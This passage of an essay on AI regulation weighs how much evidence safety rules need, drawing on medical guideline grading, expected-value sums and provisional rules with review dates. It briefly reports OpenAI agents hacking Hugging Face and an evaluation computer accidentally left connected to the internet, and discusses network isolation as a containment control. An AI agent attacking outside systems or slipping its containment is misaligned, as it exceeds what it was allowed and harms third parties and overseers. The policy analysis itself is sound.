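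They list 15 goals for such rules. Governments would set up AI institutes and keep a register of frontier models. Developers would document each model's basic features, internal and independent risk assessments, their plans for reducing risk, their security, their computing power, how they would shut a model down, and how people use it after release. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and report incidents.

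The two camps agree on much of this. The 17 researchers and three others have since called for policy that helps produce evidence faster, through testing before release, disclosure, incident reporting and legal protection for outside researchers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend similar measures. The camps differ mainly over how much proof a substantive rule needs and how far to trust the evidence that companies and academics have produced so far.

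Bommasani and colleagues take a middle position. Like Casado, they want officials to focus on marginal risk, but they count modelling, simulations, attempts to break a system and historical cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. That prediction is reliable because the physics behind it has passed many other tests. No theory of AI has a comparable record, so a simulation of an AI disaster deserves less confidence, at least until similar simulations have predicted something that people could check.

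*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* takes a more extreme position, objecting that evaluators let companies continue development until someone shows that a system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. Since evaluators admit that they can't currently establish a frontier model's safety, this standard would stop most frontier development. In many cases the evidence is too weak to show either safety or danger, so the choice of who bears the burden of proof decides the outcome.

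### The case against acting early

Casper and colleagues consider the objection that their 15 goals would burden developers. They reply that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones, and that the leading companies have already promised to do many of these things. This is a good reply for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but a weaker one for a small company that has made no such promises and has no compliance staff. The two kinds of rule also overlap, since a compulsory label changes the product and an outside assessment can delay a release by weeks.

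Another objection is that rules are hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to argue for acting before a technology's design becomes fixed. Engineers had warned about weak security since the 1970s, but little changed, and in 1988 a student's program infected 5% to 10% of connected computers within a day. The weaknesses remained because so much already depended on the old design. Hasty rules can become fixed in the same way. Once companies have hired auditors and auditors have formed a trade association, many people have a reason to keep an audit requirement even if it achieves nothing.

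Many useless practices survive in medicine. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, a review of research on how doctors abandon such practices, cites studies that put the share of low-value practices at 16% to 46%, depending on how the researchers looked for them. Those studies didn't sample all of medicine, so the percentages can't be applied to AI rules, but they give reason to doubt that bad rules will disappear on their own.

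A useless rule can also do harm by reassuring people. A hospital that believes its clinicians catch the AI's mistakes may not pay for a better AI, and a legislature that has passed an audit law may consider the problem solved. Process rules carry this risk too, because they may not produce useful evidence. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, produced few published audits.

However, delay also does harm, which people tend to forget once a rule is familiar. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that belts have since saved more than 8,900 American lives a year. Even if the benefit had been much smaller in the 1960s, when there were fewer cars, many people would have died because of the nine-year delay.

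Transformer, a publication about AI policy, suggests "if-then" commitments, like those in the companies' frameworks, as a compromise. Restrictions would begin only once there is evidence of a dangerous ability, so sceptics who expect none to appear lose little by agreeing. This helps settle when to act, but not whether the agreed safeguard will work. The evidence meant to trigger the safeguard may also be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its biology tests.

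### How medicine acts on weak evidence

Doctors can't put off every decision until a trial is finished either. The GRADE system, which health policy panels use to assess a measure's effects separately from its costs, handles this by giving each recommendation two grades. One rates the certainty of the evidence, from very low to high, and the other rates the strength of the recommendation. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that randomised trials start with a high rating for certainty and observational studies with a low one, and that panels then adjust for problems such as bias. A strong recommendation means that almost every well-informed patient would choose the treatment, while a weak one means that most would but some would not.

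The two grades are still connected. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises panels to make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, except in special circumstances. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example of each of the five exceptions. The AI examples in the last column are hypothetical.

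| Exception | Medical example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is life-threatening and the treatment might help | Use a more toxic drug that may save patients with a severe fungal infection | Require filters on requests about biological weapons |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is clear | Don't inject anaesthetic behind the eye for cataract surgery | Don't require a review that is known to delay emergency care |
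| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Treat a lymphoma linked to stomach bacteria with antibiotics, not surgery or radiation | Require one chatbot notice instead of one every three hours, if they seem to work equally well |
| Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be riskier or costlier | Don't give thyroid hormones for a mildly underactive thyroid | Don't require a second reviewer, if trials show that one catches as many errors |
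| The benefit is uncertain and the harm could be catastrophic | Don't combine two kinds of anti-clotting drug in chronic artery disease | Don't let an AI agent run a power grid for an unproven saving |

The first exception only partly fits AI catastrophes. The doctor knows that the patient has the infection and that it can kill, and is unsure only about the drug. With a filter against biological weapons, people also disagree about how large the danger is. The last exception covers a danger that is merely possible, but it leads a panel to advise against doing something, so it supports limits on risky uses of AI more easily than it supports any particular safeguard.

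Panels often ignore the limits on these exceptions. In American heart and cancer guidelines, Yao and colleagues found 354 strong recommendations that rested on low-quality evidence, and only 66 of them fitted an exception. When the evidence was poor, panels that relied on consensus had about twice the odds of making a strong recommendation. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* reports on eight national guidelines, none of which cited an exception. The researchers could fit 55 of 78 such recommendations to one afterwards. Finding an exception that fits is much easier in hindsight, so a regulator who wants to use one should name it when proposing the rule.

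Cardiology has had decades of large trials, but most of its advice isn't based on them. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) examined about 10,900 recommendations in 76 European and American heart guidelines published from 2013 to 2024. Only 14% had the best level of evidence, which requires several randomised trials or one large one, and 46% were based on expert opinion. Even so, 49% were strong recommendations. These proportions barely changed over the 12 years. A 2009 review, described in NEJM Journal Watch, found that 11% of recommendations had the best evidence, and a later count of 2,930 American heart recommendations, reported in Physician's Weekly, found that 8.5% did.

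Other specialties are similar. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,582 recommendations from 23 American medical societies and found that 10% had strong evidence. Of the strong recommendations, 73% had less than strong evidence. That figure slightly overstates the problem because it includes the 34% with moderate evidence, which is enough for a strong recommendation under GRADE. The other 40% had weak evidence, no evidence, or evidence that nobody had rated.

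A regulator who refused to impose any AI rule without a randomised trial would demand much stronger evidence than cardiologists do. But cardiology guidelines show the level of evidence beside each recommendation, and doctors can depart from them when a patient's case is unusual. AI laws don't carry such grades, and companies have to obey them in every case. A compulsory rule is therefore at least as demanding as a strong recommendation, and the people who write it should at minimum publish how certain they are that it works.

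### Do some safeguards need no trial?

People who think a trial would be silly often cite parachutes. *Clinical Animal Behaviour* retells a famous joke in which Smith and Pell searched for randomised trials showing that parachutes save people who jump out of planes. They found none, and suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine take part in one. Yeh and colleagues later ran the trial using aircraft parked on the ground. Of the 92 people they approached, 23 agreed to jump, and the parachutes made no difference to deaths or serious injuries.

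Smith and Pell were right that some effects are too obvious to need a trial. The sequel to their paper adds that a trial can miss a real effect if none of its participants are in danger. A test of a misuse filter can miss the filter's effect for the same reason if the model is too weak to help an attacker.

A safeguard does not need a trial if its effect is very large and quick, and if people know what would happen without it. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses a possible medical example, the cancer drug dostarlimab. In a study without a comparison group, all of the first 12 patients with a certain type of rectal cancer had a complete response, meaning that doctors could find no sign of the tumour. If the usual treatment did this for a quarter of patients, the chance of all 12 responding would be about 1 in 17 million. But if a harm normally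 strikes one person in 100, there is an 89% chance that 12 people will all escape it without treatment. A short run without harm is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard against a rare AI harm works, however dramatic the harm is.

A few AI controls do resemble parachutes, in that nobody needs a trial to establish that they work. Unplugging a test computer from every network stops the model on it from attacking other companies over the internet. Someone still has to check that the computer is unplugged, since a configuration error connected Anthropic's hacking evaluations to the real internet. Clinician review, audits, filters and chatbot reminders are different, because their effect depends on how people respond to them.

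Many treatments that turned out not to work also looked obvious. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* found 396 medical reversals, in which a trial contradicted an established practice. Doctors can therefore be confidently wrong about hundreds of practices, even though they see their patients again. The number doesn't show how often established practices fail, because journals may prefer to publish surprising results.

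### What a rule is worth

Weak evidence can still be enough to justify a rule if the rule is cheap and the harm is large. Suppose a control costs 10 million dollars a year and would avert 200 million dollars of expected harm a year if it works. Its value is:

expected net benefit = chance that it works × harm averted if it works − cost

If the control has a 5% chance of working, it averts 10 million dollars of harm on average, which equals its cost. Above 5%, it is worth requiring, so someone could support the rule even if they think the control will probably fail.

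The 200 million is an estimate. It might represent a 1% chance each year of a disaster that costs 20 billion. If the chance is really 0.1%, a control that works prevents an expected loss of only 20 million, and it needs a 50% chance of working to be worth the money. People who agree on how well a safeguard works and what it costs can therefore disagree about requiring it because they estimate the danger differently.

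A 5% threshold is right only for controls that can't cause harm. Suppose that the control has a 20% chance of working, a 10% chance of adding 100 million dollars of harm a year, and a 70% chance of doing nothing. On average, it then averts 40 million dollars of harm a year, adds 10 million and costs 10 million, for a net benefit of 20 million. If the chance of adding harm were 30% and the chance of working were still 20%, the net benefit would be zero.

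Over ten years, the control with a 10% chance of backfiring is worth $200 million if nobody ever checks whether it works. Suppose a one-year study costing $5 million would settle that. The government could wait for the result, or it could impose the rule at once and repeal it if the control turns out not to work.

| Policy | Expected net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Impose the rule and never check | $200 million |
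| Study the control for a year, then impose the rule only if it works | $337 million |
| Impose the rule now, study it for a year, and repeal it if it fails | $357 million |
| The same, but half of failed rules survive | $276 million |

Testing is worth far more than it costs. Even if the study missed one in five working controls and wrongly passed one in twenty failed controls, waiting for its results would be worth about 260 million. It is less clear whether to impose the rule during the study. Doing so gains only the 20 million from the first year, and that gain disappears if a failed rule has more than about a 12% chance of staying in force. The decision can therefore depend on how hard the rule is to repeal.

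But delay can be just as hard to end. If there is a 10% chance that the legislature does nothing even after a good result, waiting is worth 34 million less, and acting first is better unless more than about a third of failed rules survive. People who remember tobacco will worry about legislatures failing to act, while people who remember useless regulations will worry about failed rules surviving. Someone could count how often each has happened in a particular legislature.

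The calculation assumes that a year is long enough to find out whether the control works. A year is usually too short for a control against a rare catastrophe, because a study can test only the steps that lead to the harm. Waiting is then worth less, since the government may be nearly as uncertain at the end of the year as at the start.

### Who supplies the evidence?

American agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied what evidence these comments contain. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used software to extract the sources each comment cited.

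Businesses were the largest group but cited relatively few sources. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material and found little sign of it in the comments. They think the companies' thin evidence conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

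That is a fair criticism of any company that makes both kinds of comment, but not all the businesses in the study are AI developers, and the study didn't link each business's comments to its demands. A business that cites few sources may also have plenty of evidence. For example, a developer may have excellent data on how often its filters fail but prefer not to publish them.

The study also gives a reason to look beyond the number of citations. More than half of the 779 commenters in one part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all these self-citations. The 38 included civil society groups and universities as well as businesses and trade associations. An official who reads ten comments that all cite the same institute has only one source. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed,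 which is probably unavoidable in a field that moves this fast.

Tran and colleagues seem too generous in calling civil society groups "honest brokers" for citing many kinds of source. A campaigner can collect statutes, studies and news stories that all support one side. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine what each citation was for or whether it influenced anyone. They also can't tell how many citations were about whether a control works rather than how dangerous AI is. An agency could find out by asking every commenter to name the control they support or oppose, the effect they expect, and the best evidence for it.

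Some of the evidence can come only from the companies, which is why Cotra argued in September 2026 that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement. On the risk of losing control of AI, she thinks governments and companies talk too much about verifying safety claims and too little about producing evidence. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for many ways to test them, and publishing as much of what they find as possible.

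She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence and not just the verdict. AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately. Publication would also let outside scientists, who have less to gain from moving fast, join the debate over standards. Finally, it would help readers tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company that gave it access.

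Her own work shows that this can be done only in part. When METR, where she works, investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. It could publish much less about the pace of research at Anthropic because of the company's redactions. Where secrecy is unavoidable, a second team with the same access could repeat the analysis without seeing the first team's conclusion. If the two teams disagreed, the public would learn that the conclusion depends on who does the analysis.

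### Provisional rules

A government that can't wait for good evidence can write a rule so that the evidence arrives later. Such a rule needs four things that ordinary rules often lack. For compulsory clinician review of AI diagnoses, they might look like this:

1. A stated hypothesis. The law says what it expects, for example that reviewers will correct at least 40% of wrong diagnoses and spoil no more than 1% of right ones. *Declare and Justify* (2024) makes a similar demand of developers, who should state the assumptions behind their safety tests. One common assumption is that a model lacks dangerous abilities if evaluators can't get it to do well on substitute tasks.
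2. Built-in measurement. Hospitals start on dates drawn by lot, and they plant known errors among old cases. The law provides the money for this, and gives the analysis to someone other than the hospitals or the agency that wrote the rule.
3. A review date. Two years would be long enough to collect the data and short enough to matter.
4. A condition for repeal. The law names the result that would end the rule, and says what happens if no result arrives.

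The review date is especially important for AI because a control's effect can change even if the control doesn't. As the AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that they might wrongly change. If the AI got only 20 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong, the reviewers in the hypothesis would fix 8 errors and introduce about 10. The rule would still meet both of its targets but make diagnoses slightly worse, so the condition for repeal should depend on the net number of errors. Bommasani and colleagues similarly want a way to update the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers, and to replace the measure the thresholds use if it stops being useful.

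Planned reviews are easy to forget, and a conditional rule becomes permanent in practice if nobody tracks its conditions. Gomes and colleagues scored heart guidelines on whether they set out a procedure for updating, and the average was 1.6 out of 7. Bommasani and colleagues praise American pesticide regulation, in which regulators reassess products as knowledge improves and can let a company sell a product under a conditional registration. But in 2013 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Environmental Protection Agency had no reliable way to track whether companies with such registrations had sent in the data they owed.

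If no result arrives, whether a rule stays in force should depend on the kind of rule. An expensive control against a common harm should lapse, because its supporters had ample opportunity to measure its effect. An inexpensive duty to report incidents can stay in force, since keeping it by mistake would do little harm and the reports may help to evaluate other rules.

A safeguard against a catastrophe shouldn't lapse just because several years have passed without one, since those years would probably have been quiet anyway. Reviewers should test the steps that lead to the harm. For a filter against biological weapons, they could run an uplift trial with the newest model. If novices do no better with the unfiltered model than with a search engine, the filter has nothing to prevent yet, and the government could suspend the requirement until a more capable model appears. If they do much better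 with the model even with the filter on, the filter is failing, and repealing the requirement without replacing it would leave the danger in place.
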